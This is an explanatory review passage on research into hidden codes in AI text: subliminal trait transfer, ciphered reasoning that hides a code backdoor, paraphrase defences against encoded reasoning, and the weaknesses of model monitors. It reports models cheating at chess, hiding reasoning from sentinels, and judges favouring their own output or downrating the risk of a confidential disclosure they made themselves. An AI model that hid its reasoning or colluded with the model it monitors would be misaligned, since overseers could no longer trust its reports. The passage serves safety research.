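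The sentinel also has to be independent in a way that suits the purpose of the test. If the aim is to protect human readers, a code that every language model understands and no person does is still a problem, but a model used as the sentinel would detect no gap. For such cases, Anwar and colleagues suggest using people as the sentinel, or a model that approximates what people understand.

A sentinel related to the receiver may cause a similar problem. In their most realistic experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while hiding a backdoor in a program, a fault that a secret input would trigger. They tested how well other models could find the secret input from the reasoning. The gap grew as GPT-4.1 had more practice with the cipher, but it was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that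 models from the same family may be able to partly read each other's ciphers, although GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the difference.

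## Hidden signals that only models of common origin pick up

Dingeto's private codes formed while two models trained together, with a reward for successful communication. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up information from a related model's text without any such reward. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, writes text that has nothing to do with the trait. A "student" model trains on that text and acquires the trait.

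### Number lists that pass on a preference

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student. The teacher's instructions included "You love owls". When a user asked it to continue a list such as 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, it replied with more numbers, like 654, 823 and 571. The researchers discarded any reply that wasn't purely numbers in the requested format. They then trained the student, an ordinary copy of Qwen that never saw the instructions, on thousands of these lists, and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 20 times each.

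The result depends heavily on how the student trains. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher told to love cats, a student named the cat 87% of the time if training could adjust only a very small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), and 3% of the time if it could adjust every weight. An earlier paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), attributed the whole effect to LoRA. But when Feng and colleagues used 500,000 lists, adjusting every weight also produced the effect. They suspect that a student with few adjustable weights, or with a lot of data, can't just memorise individual lists and has to learn what they have in common.

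Training on any model's output might change a student, so the experiment needs a control. In *Beyond Owls*, a follow-up by some of the original researchers, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words. The teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed anything that mentioned spelling or counting letters. They trained a control student on answers to the same instructions from a model that hadn't learned to count letters.

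| Model | Letter counts it got right |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 27.3% |
| Control student | 26.6% |
| Student of the counting teacher | 44.1% |
| Counting teacher | 97.6% |

The two students differed only in the source of their training answers, so the gain must come from the teacher. Undesirable traits can spread too. In the same study, students trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of their own games, compared with 10.9% for the model without this training.

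### Teachers and students of different origin

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with letter counting. After they trained Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, on the Qwen teacher's answers, it counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, because direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%. But it started from a lower level than Qwen, so it had less existing ability for the teacher's text to strengthen.

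Later experiments found some transfer between unrelated models, though it was usually weak. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million of Qwen's number lists, after which it named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. Qwen students trained on the same data named it in 57% to 80%.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested which parts of a shared origin matter. The experiments used Pythia, a family of small models that includes versions with different random starting weights and versions trained on the text in a different order. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical gain when this happened. OLMo is a separate model family.

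| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these rates are well above chance, so common origin isn't necessary. But it makes a large difference, and even reading the same text in a different order removes most of the effect.

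The advantage of common origin can disappear when the student gets more information. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every next token and found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's origin. Those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so the preference was not well hidden. In a related version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names sharply reduced how much of the preference transferred.

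### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as the teacher. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, summarise it as follows: one step of training on the teacher's outputs, whatever those outputs are about, can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's. If Δ_T is the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and Δ_S is the change in the student's weights, then

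Δ_T · Δ_S ≥ 0.

If the teacher's weight change Δ_T is small, its outputs differ from the original model's by about JΔ_T, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. A student that starts from the original model and minimises squared error changes each weight in proportion to how much that would reduce this difference. Its weight change is therefore Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, where η is the size of the step. The dot product of Δ_S and Δ_T is η‖JΔ_T‖², which can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's.

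A toy model has two weights, a and b, that both start at zero. Its preference for owls is a, and the number it writes is a + b. Training one copy, the teacher, on owls raises its a to 1, so it now writes 1 instead of 0. A second copy, the student, learns to write 1 by raising both weights equally, which leaves it with a = b = 0.5. The student now prefers owls, although its training data contained only numbers. An unrelated model might write b − a instead. It would learn to write 1 by moving to a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, and would therefore dislike owls.

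The theorem doesn't establish how far the student moves, or whether it moves far enough for the trait to show. It also doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting weights.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no purpose. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the ten digit outputs, but the extra outputs change too because they depend on the same inner layers. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and is trained only on images of random noise, to match the teacher's extra outputs. Afterwards it can recognise digits. Brockers and colleagues reached about 83% accuracy with a single extra output and enough noise images, compared with about 10% for guessing.

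They then gave parts of the student new random weights before training it. New weights in the inner layers weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it, as long as there were enough extra outputs. With new weights for the digit outputs, the student did no better than guessing. So in this network, only the output layers have to match. This condition is looser than the theorem's, but two networks with independently chosen random weights still wouldn't meet it.

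### What the text carries

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues trace the effect in language models to a single direction in the activations (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026). Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its activations by roughly the same amount in the same direction each time. A student trained on the teacher's number lists learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists, its students acquired almost none of the preference.

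The same shift has different side effects in different models, which would explain why unrelated students learn so little. When Blank and colleagues shifted a model's activations towards a trait, the model usually got better at predicting number lists it had written with that trait. But shifting OLMo in its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

A single direction probably doesn't fully explain more complicated traits. Dubiński and colleagues trained one directly for letter counting, and the model using it never gave the right answer when the count was above ten, the highest in the training data. Their best student model got 11.1% of those higher counts right.

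Some of the signal is in which numbers the teacher writes most often. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists of random numbers, in which each number was as likely to appear as it was to start one of the teacher's lists. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the teacher's numbers between lists removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers can matter too.

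The signal is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students come to prefer things similar to the teacher's favourite, and that their preference for these often increases more than their preference for the favourite itself.

A trait passes between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers, probably because some of it remains readable. Feng and colleagues examined a teacher model's answers to everyday questions, where the teacher had a preference for Catholicism. A filter had already removed the answers that seemed to refer to it, but about one in 200 of the rest still contained words like "grace" or "reverence", hints that an unrelated model can pick up without sharing any hidden code with the teacher. When Gemini filtered a new set of answers more strictly, students trained on them named Catholicism about half as often.

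### Training on a text and reading it

Experiments on subliminal learning show that text can carry signals that mostly benefit models of the same origin, and that these signals can survive a filter, but they don't show that such signals raise explanation scores. The student models were trained on thousands of texts, which changed their weights, while GPT-4 reads a neuron explanation once, with its weights fixed. Even the smallest set of number lists in Feng and colleagues' main experiments had 10,000 lists, so the signal in any one list is probably very faint.

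The signal would also have to vary with the neuron or activation being explained. A teacher's love of cats is the same in every list it writes, so, like the remarks about Carthage in Zhang and Turner's experiment, it can't help a decoder tell one neuron or activation from another.

Natural language autoencoders come closer to the conditions for subliminal learning, because the reconstructor is a copy of the target model and trains on many explanations. Some false claims in the explanations might carry hidden signals, but nobody has shown that they do. One could test this by training two new reconstructors on the same finished explanations, one starting from the target's weights and the other from an unrelated model's. The unrelated model would first need extra training to learn the target's activation format. Otherwise it would do worse even if the explanations carried no hidden signals.

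### A new word and the model's account of it

An experiment at Google DeepMind tests explanations that affect a model when it reads them. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and trained only the numbers that represent the word. Each training example had a question, the instruction "Give me a … answer" with the new word in the gap, and an answer of a certain kind, such as a single sentence. Gemma learned to give single-sentence answers when a prompt contained the word.

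The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant, which they call self-verbalization. To check the reply, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. This is self-decoding, since Gemma both suggests the meaning and responds to it. The score is the share of the possible change in behaviour that the replacement produces:

score = (result with replacement − usual result) / (result in training examples − usual result).

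Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers averaged 1.2. Gemma gave "statement" as one synonym, and asking for "a statement answer" lowered the average to 7.0. The score for "statement" is therefore (7.0 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 86%.

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
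| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven behaviours | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemini produced the long descriptions by condensing Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word into one instruction. The questions contained the new word, so Gemma often displayed the behaviour while describing it, and Gemini could have based the instruction on the displayed behaviour instead of Gemma's description.

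A high score also doesn't guarantee that the description is accurate. In the wrong-answers case, the training examples were meant to be factually wrong or flawed, but the long description called for random words, misspellings and incomplete sentences. It scored 127%, possibly because those aren't correct answers either, yet a person reading it would get a poor idea of what Gemma had been trained to do.

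Many of the synonyms look odd. For wrong answers, Gemma suggested "tiny" and "little", and for frequent use of "like", it suggested "solitary" and "lone". This is probably because training started both new words from the numbers that represent "single", so Gemma may have been partly describing that starting point rather than what it had learned.

Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that seem unrelated to people but produce the intended behaviour in a model. Their main example is "lack", which Gemma offered as a synonym for the single-sentence word. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe included the line "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Asking for "a record answer" left the length almost unchanged, so an odd request doesn't always have this effect.

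Gemma's explanation falsely described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", then listed "lack" among its synonyms. That synonym worked anyway, so testing it could not have exposed the invented etymology.

"Lack" also worked on a second model. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for "lack" answers, the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. This was an informal test of one word, and both models come from Google, so it is weak evidence of how often such synonyms transfer or whether they would work on another company's model. The claim that people wouldn't understand "lack" is the researchers' judgement. Some people might guess that a "lack" answer leaves things out.

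If such words do transfer widely, they would keep working after a switch to an unrelated decoder, unlike the signals in number lists. They would be a real example of the codes for which Anwar and colleagues suggest using people as the sentinel.

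## Paraphrasing as a test and a defence

In a paraphrase test, a second model rewrites an explanation in different words with the same meaning, and the original decoder reads the new version. Any drop in the score is an estimate of how much information the original wording carried. This test is much less work than replacing the decoder, because nobody has to train another one.

Suppose the decoder always gets both the topic and the tone right when the explainer writes "concerns tax law" for a formal tone and "is about tax law" for a casual one. A paraphraser with no information about this pattern might turn both phrases into "the subject is tax law". The decoder still gets the topic right every time, but it has to guess the tone, so its accuracy on tone falls from 100% to 50%.

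Real results are harder to interpret than this one. The score can drop because the paraphraser left out something true. It can also hold steady even though the explanation contains a code, if the code is carried by the meaning, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

### Rewording NLA explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for steganography between the two halves of their NLAs by shuffling the points in each explanation, paraphrasing it, or translating it into French before giving it to the reconstructor. Each change lowered FVE only slightly. If the pair were gradually building up a code, one would expect the drop to grow during training, but it didn't. The French result is perhaps the most impressive, since translation replaces nearly every word.

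Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think an NLA would probably gradually develop steganography under enough optimisation pressure. Their tests cover only the amount of training they did.

Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially, and the drops may have grown late in training. One removed contradictory claims to make the explanation coherent, and the other compressed it to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the losses to missing information, which is reasonable because a summary has to leave things out. But the missing information could have been either factual or part of a code. For example, an explanation might set a story in a forest in one passage and at a market in another. FVE would fall if the rewrite deleted "forest" and the reconstructor lost a fact, but it would also fall if the rewrite deleted "market" and the pair had been using that word to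 mean something else.

Denamganaï ran a similar test in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, partly to check that unfamiliar wording wasn't the reason the reconstructor had trouble rejecting explanations with one false claim. An ordinary Qwen model that had taken no part in the NLA's training rewrote explanations from 60 conversations. The light version changed only the vocabulary, and the heavy version changed the structure too. If z is the original explanation, z′ the rewritten one, z* an explanation of a different activation and R the reconstructor, the loss is

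loss = angle between R(z) and R(z′) / angle between R(z) and R(z*).

A loss of 0 means the rewrite made no difference, and a loss of 1 means it moved the reconstruction as far as describing a different activation would. The median loss from rewriting was 0.021. If the other activation's explanation led to a reconstruction 50 degrees away, the median loss would be a movement of about one degree. The reconstructor still picked the right activation out of 40 for 91.7% of explanations, the same as before rewriting. Denamganaï had predicted substantial damage before running the experiment.

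Shuffling all the words in an explanation caused a loss of 0.152, about seven times as much. Denamganaï concludes that any convention the pair shares concerns word order rather than word choice. I think this is weak evidence for that, because scrambled English also loses its ordinary meaning. A person couldn't tell from a shuffled sentence whether Alice had lent Bob a book or Bob had lent Alice one.

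About 5% of the rewrites did much worse than the median, causing a loss above 0.25, although a language model judge had found their meaning unchanged. A reader can't tell from the text which ones these are. They could contain wording that the reconstructor relies on in some unusual way, or the rewriter could have dropped a detail without the judge noticing.

Denamganaï also compared the outside model's rewrites with substitutions that the verbalizer itself had ranked highly, matched for the amount of text changed. The outside rewrites did more damage, by 0.073 on the same scale. The evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.041), but it suggests that the reconstructor is somewhat better at decoding the verbalizer's word choices than another model's.

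### What masking adds

Dingeto applied a wider range of changes to the explanations of a released Qwen NLA, using the same reconstruction score as in the audit of web text.

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask words like "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask nouns, verbs and other content words | 0.04 |

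A paraphrase keeps 89% of the score, so most of the score can't depend on the exact wording. Dingeto argues that a code in the surface form of the text would produce the opposite pattern, in which rewording lowers the score a lot and masking the content words lowers it only a little.

That seems right for codes made of phrasing or punctuation, but the table doesn't rule out private codes like the one in Dingeto's story experiment, where the reconstructor relied on "market" in a story set in a forest. Because "market" is a content word, masking it would destroy the code, while a paraphrase would probably keep the word. An NLA full of such codes could therefore produce much the same table.

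### Rewording a model's reasoning

When a model reasons in text before it answers, it reads its own writing, so the same worry applies. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A language model reworded the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model then continued the reasoning and answered. The original model did about as well as with its own wording.

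The strength of this evidence depends on the questions. On three of the eight sets, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, so a paraphrase could hardly have done any harm. The algebra problems were a better test, because the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%.

The model in that study predates current reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write long reasoning texts, often called scratchpads. Because this training rewards correct answers, it could in principle also reward hidden shortcuts in the text. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) tested an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for such shortcuts.

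Roger collected 10,000 scratchpads in which the model had solved a maths problem correctly, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. Roger then trained two copies of the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which hadn't had the reinforcement learning, one on the paraphrases and the other on the originals. If the original wording had held hidden information that helped the model solve problems, the copy trained on paraphrases should have been worse at maths. On 1,500 attempts at a standard set of problems, the two copies did about equally well.

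A small gap doesn't by itself mean that there was little hidden reasoning, because the paraphrases may have removed only part of it. Roger offers a rough upper limit. Suppose that paraphrasing destroyed at least a fifth of whatever the wording carried. Then

contribution of hidden reasoning ≤ gap / 0.2 = 5 × gap,

which comes to about 7 percentage points. Having a scratchpad at all was worth more than 50 points. The "fifth" is a judgement based on reading the paraphrases, not a measurement, and Roger adds that a gap of around 5 points on a future model would be very concerning.

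Roger also removed words at random from the training scratchpads of a weaker model. Removing 5% of the words reduced accuracy slightly and removing 20% reduced it a lot, with no significant difference between original and paraphrased scratchpads. Roger calls the result ambiguous, since damaged text may just be hard to learn from.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's system card, training on paraphrased scratchpads again did not hurt performance. Anwar and colleagues write that no other leading AI company has publicly reported an evaluation meant to rule out encoded reasoning.

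They are also sceptical of the method. The copy that trains on the original scratchpads may not see enough examples to learn the code. Both copies would then do without it and perform equally well, even though the original model was using it. A gap between the copies could also be misleading, if the paraphrases are just harder to learn from.

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) gives some independent reason to expect null results here. It reports that models learn to hide a message in a text more easily than they learn to hide a chain of reasoning. An NLA needs only the easier skill, because the verbalizer has to pass on information but doesn't have to do any hidden reasoning. The reassuring results on scratchpads are therefore weak evidence that NLAs don't hide messages.

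### Codes that survive a faithful paraphrase

A perfect paraphraser preserves meaning, so it will preserve any code that uses false statements. If the verbalizer falsely writes that Mia is at the market, a good paraphrase might change "market" to "marketplace", and a good French translation would change "at the market" to *au marché*. The reconstructor started out as a language model that had learned how these expressions are related, so it can probably still use them, but a person who reads the new version is still misled.

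The table compares what a paraphrase and a change of decoder would each be expected to do with four ways of carrying extra information.

| What carries the information | After a faithful paraphrase | With an independent decoder |
|---|---|---|
| "Concerns" for a formal tone, "about" for a casual one | Usually lost | Lost |
| The order of the points | Lost only if the paraphraser reorders them | Lost |
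| "Market" used for something other than a market | Mostly kept | Lost |
| A gloomy tone in the summary of a loan application | Kept if the paraphraser preserves tone | Kept |

The third row matters most for NLAs. The paraphrase tests on released NLAs are good evidence against codes in phrasing, but they provide very little evidence about codes in false claims. Finding those requires an independent decoder, or comparing which claims are true with which claims the reconstructor relies on.

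Changing the reconstructor does seem to make reconstruction worse in practice. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes work by Anurin (2026), who found that one model's reconstructor could use explanations from another model's NLA, but that reconstruction worsened by the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Private codes could explain part of this drop, but so could harmless differences between the two models, and nobody has separated the two effects.

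Paraphrasing has the same limitation when applied to scratchpads. In the discussion below the post, Roger says that it would not remove codes in a scratchpad's meaning, which makes them more worrying than codes in its syntax. Roger guesses that the two kinds are about equally rare in current models, but the experiment tested only the syntax.

### Paraphrasers that share the convention

A paraphraser can also preserve a code by accident if it shares the explainer's associations. Denamganaï's paraphraser was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the NLA being tested is built on Qwen2.5-7B. The paraphraser had never trained with the pair, so it couldn't have learned a code that the pair developed in training. But it could well share associations that were already in the Qwen weights, which Denamganaï lists as a limitation.

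Roger's paraphraser was an older Claude model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one commenter suggested that the newer model might have inherited its hidden reasoning from the older one. Roger agreed that the choice wasn't ideal, but would be very surprised if Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recognise and preserve such a code. The choice was also practical, because a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was very hard to get to paraphrase long texts.

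The obvious fix is to repeat the test with paraphrasers from several unrelated model families. If one family's rewrites reduce decoding performance much more than another's, and both preserve the content equally well, the family with the smaller drop may be preserving something that the other removes. None of these studies made that comparison.

A paraphraser can also preserve a hidden signal by rewriting it consistently. Suppose a model uses a numbered list when it is about to write an equation and a bulleted list otherwise. If the paraphraser always swaps numbers and bullets, the signal is reversed but still there. A fixed decoder would misread it, but a model that trains on the paraphrases can learn the reversed version. This weakness affects Roger's design but not the NLA tests, in which the reconstructor isn't retrained. Roger tried to reduce it by telling the paraphraser to follow standard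 formatting and by sampling its output with some randomness.

### Paraphrases that change the content

The opposite error is to attribute a loss to a code when bad paraphrasing caused it. In one of Roger's published examples, the model correctly works out in its scratchpad that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then writes, "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphraser changed this to "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation," which replaces a precaution with a false statement.

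Roger's main comparison came out nearly equal despite such changes. If there had been a gap, the changes would have been one possible explanation. Roger discarded scratchpads whose length changed by more than 25%, about a tenth of the total, but a length check can't catch an error like this one.

Giving both versions to an independent decoder would help show why a paraphrase lowers the score. Suppose the original decoder's score falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If the independent decoder's score also falls, from 0.60 to 0.50, the paraphrase has probably lost ordinary content that both decoders were using. If the independent decoder stays at 0.60, the loss is more likely to come from wording that only the original decoder understood. This check requires a second decoder, which removes the main attraction of the paraphrase test. The check may still be worth doing when the loss is large enough to matter.

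### Paraphrasing all the time

All of these experiments use paraphrasing to check existing text. It can also serve as a permanent defence, by always paraphrasing the writer's text before the reader sees it. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) cites Roger and Greenblatt (2023) among earlier work suggesting that paraphrasing can be effective against hidden reasoning.

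For a reasoning model, this would mean pausing after each paragraph, rewriting it, and letting the model continue from the new version. The extra text takes time and money, and the interruptions alone can hurt performance. In an exploratory experiment, Roger asked the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, and its accuracy on maths problems dropped by 7%. That would make any further drop from paraphrasing hard to interpret. Roger suggests first training a model on scratchpads that are divided into chunks but otherwise unchanged, so that it gets used to the format before paraphrasing starts.

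A paraphraser can also learn to make hidden information explicit. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite reasoning that contained code words. They rewarded it when the rewritten text closed the gap between a receiver that had the code and a sentinel that didn't, and penalized it if the receiver's answer changed. This nearly eliminated the gap, mostly by making the text more useful to the sentinel. A paraphraser trained without the reward for closing the gap did not achieve this. The method needs a task with known answers and a sentinel that really lacks the code, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model may have neither. The paraphraser might also help the sentinel by adding its own reasoning, which would make the original text look clearer than it was.

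The equivalent for an NLA would be to paraphrase every explanation during training, so that the reconstructor only reads the reworded version. The verbalizer would then get no reward for choosing "concerns" over "about". Paraphrasing would roughly double the text to generate in a process that is already expensive, and the verbalizer would no longer be rewarded for details that the paraphraser tends to drop, even true ones. Training would still reward useful false claims, so it might then favour codes like "market", which a paraphrase test can't detect.

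## Monitors that share a model with what they monitor

A monitor is a model that reads another model's actions, and often its stated reasons, and judges whether they are acceptable. For example, a monitor might decide whether to approve a coding agent's change to a program. The monitor is often a copy of the agent, so the same model writes the text and reads it, as in self-decoding. But the monitor gives a verdict instead of predicting or rebuilding something.

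If an agent's code wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year, a monitor that is a copy of the agent might approve the code because of correlated error, favouritism or deliberate collusion. In correlated error, the monitor has the same false belief and would miss the fault in anyone's code. In favouritism, it would object to the same fault in another model's code but is lenient towards its own code or a familiar style. In deliberate collusion, it recognises the fault and hides it to protect the agent, which requires a goal that the other two do not.

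Changing the writer and the monitor separately can distinguish correlated error from favouritism, as these invented figures illustrate:

| Monitor | Writer of the faulty code | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model of equal ability | The agent | 20% |
| Copy of the agent | Another model that made the same mistakes | 45% |
| Copy of the agent | The agent | 60% |

Correlated error accounts for 25 percentage points of the copy's extra misses, and favouritism for the other 15.

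### Errors that overlap more than chance

Two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore build on a measure called error consistency, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

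"Observed" is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, and six of each model's ten errors are on the same questions. Both are right on 86 questions and both are wrong on 6, so the observed agreement is 0.92. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which gives k = 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. If the second model monitored the first and missed every error it would make itself, it would miss six of the ten errors, compared with an average of one if their errors were independent.

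Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, counts only matching answers and also uses the probability each model gives each option. If the questions have four options and the models choose the same wrong option on four of their six shared errors, the observed agreement falls to 0.90. The expected agreement becomes 0.81 + 0.01/3, because independent models that are both wrong match a third of the time. If each model puts all its probability on the option it chooses, CAPA is then about 0.46.

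To test whether this similarity affects judging, the researchers had nine models mark free-text answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

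Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but correlated error could produce much of it. A judge without an answer key must rely on its own beliefs, so it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. A commenter on the web post *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* points out that the same thing would happen if a person answered a question and later marked their own answer.

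Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Question difficulty didn't seem to explain much of the rise, and they did not establish its cause.

This makes it harder to find an independent monitor. In an extreme case, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

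Adding more monitors may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would be right about 98% of the time.

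### Do judges favour their own text?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) provided the best-known early evidence that models favour their own output, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person. Without special training, GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models also tended to prefer their own summaries when asked which was better.

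The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to become better or worse at recognising their own text. The models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with this ability. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but Panickssery and colleagues accept that the correlation doesn't prove it. When they swapped the labels showing who had written each summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own on one set of articles, but the swap had no clear effect on the other set.

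A strong model may, however, prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. They looked at pairs with one correct answer and one wrong one. When the strongest Qwen model chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time.

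However, when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. The 86% matters more for a monitor, whose job is to catch mistakes.

Even the 86% isn't necessarily favouritism. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

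excess = probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer.

On factual questions, the same Qwen model gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning, but it would have chosen another model's wrong answer about 43% of the time, so the excess was only 19 points. The researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons, and found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. Results were similar, though less precise, when they used only replacements with the *same* wrong answer as the judge, so correlated error probably doesn't explain the remaining self-preference.

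This control reversed the result for the summaries from the 2024 study. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. This reversal is less certain than the results on questions with known answers, because GPT-5, a relative of GPT-4, decided which summaries were inferior.

Some favouritism seems to be real. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from those families, but no judge saw text it had written itself. Qwen's answers were the best of the four, so a Qwen judge could prefer them without favouritism. The researchers therefore compared how the same family's answers did with different judges. Qwen's answers scored 62.0% with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other judges. All four families did better with their own judge, by between 3.4 points for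 Llama and 8.4 for Gemma.

Familiar wording may partly explain the family effect. On average, judges gave each token about twice the probability when the text came from their own family rather than another. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues don't treat that as proof that familiar wording causes it.

Giving the judge detailed criteria doesn't always stop it from favoring itself. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on a medical benchmark, while Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves. The bias was lower on criteria that were easier to verify.

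### Grading an action after taking it

Judges in these studies mostly compared finished texts. A monitor often has to rate a single action, and may do so in the same conversation in which it took that action. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects the rating by asking ten models to rate actions such as code changes and the handling of emails. The action appeared either as a user's submission in a fresh conversation or as part of the model's own earlier output.

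In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software problems and rated how likely they were to be correct. In a fresh conversation, it rated a working fix higher than a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated the fix in a later turn of the conversation in which it had written it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for broken fixes. In another setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve insecure code.

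In some extreme cases, Claude Opus 4 rated the disclosure of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 after making the disclosure itself. Letting a model reason longer before rating did not consistently help.

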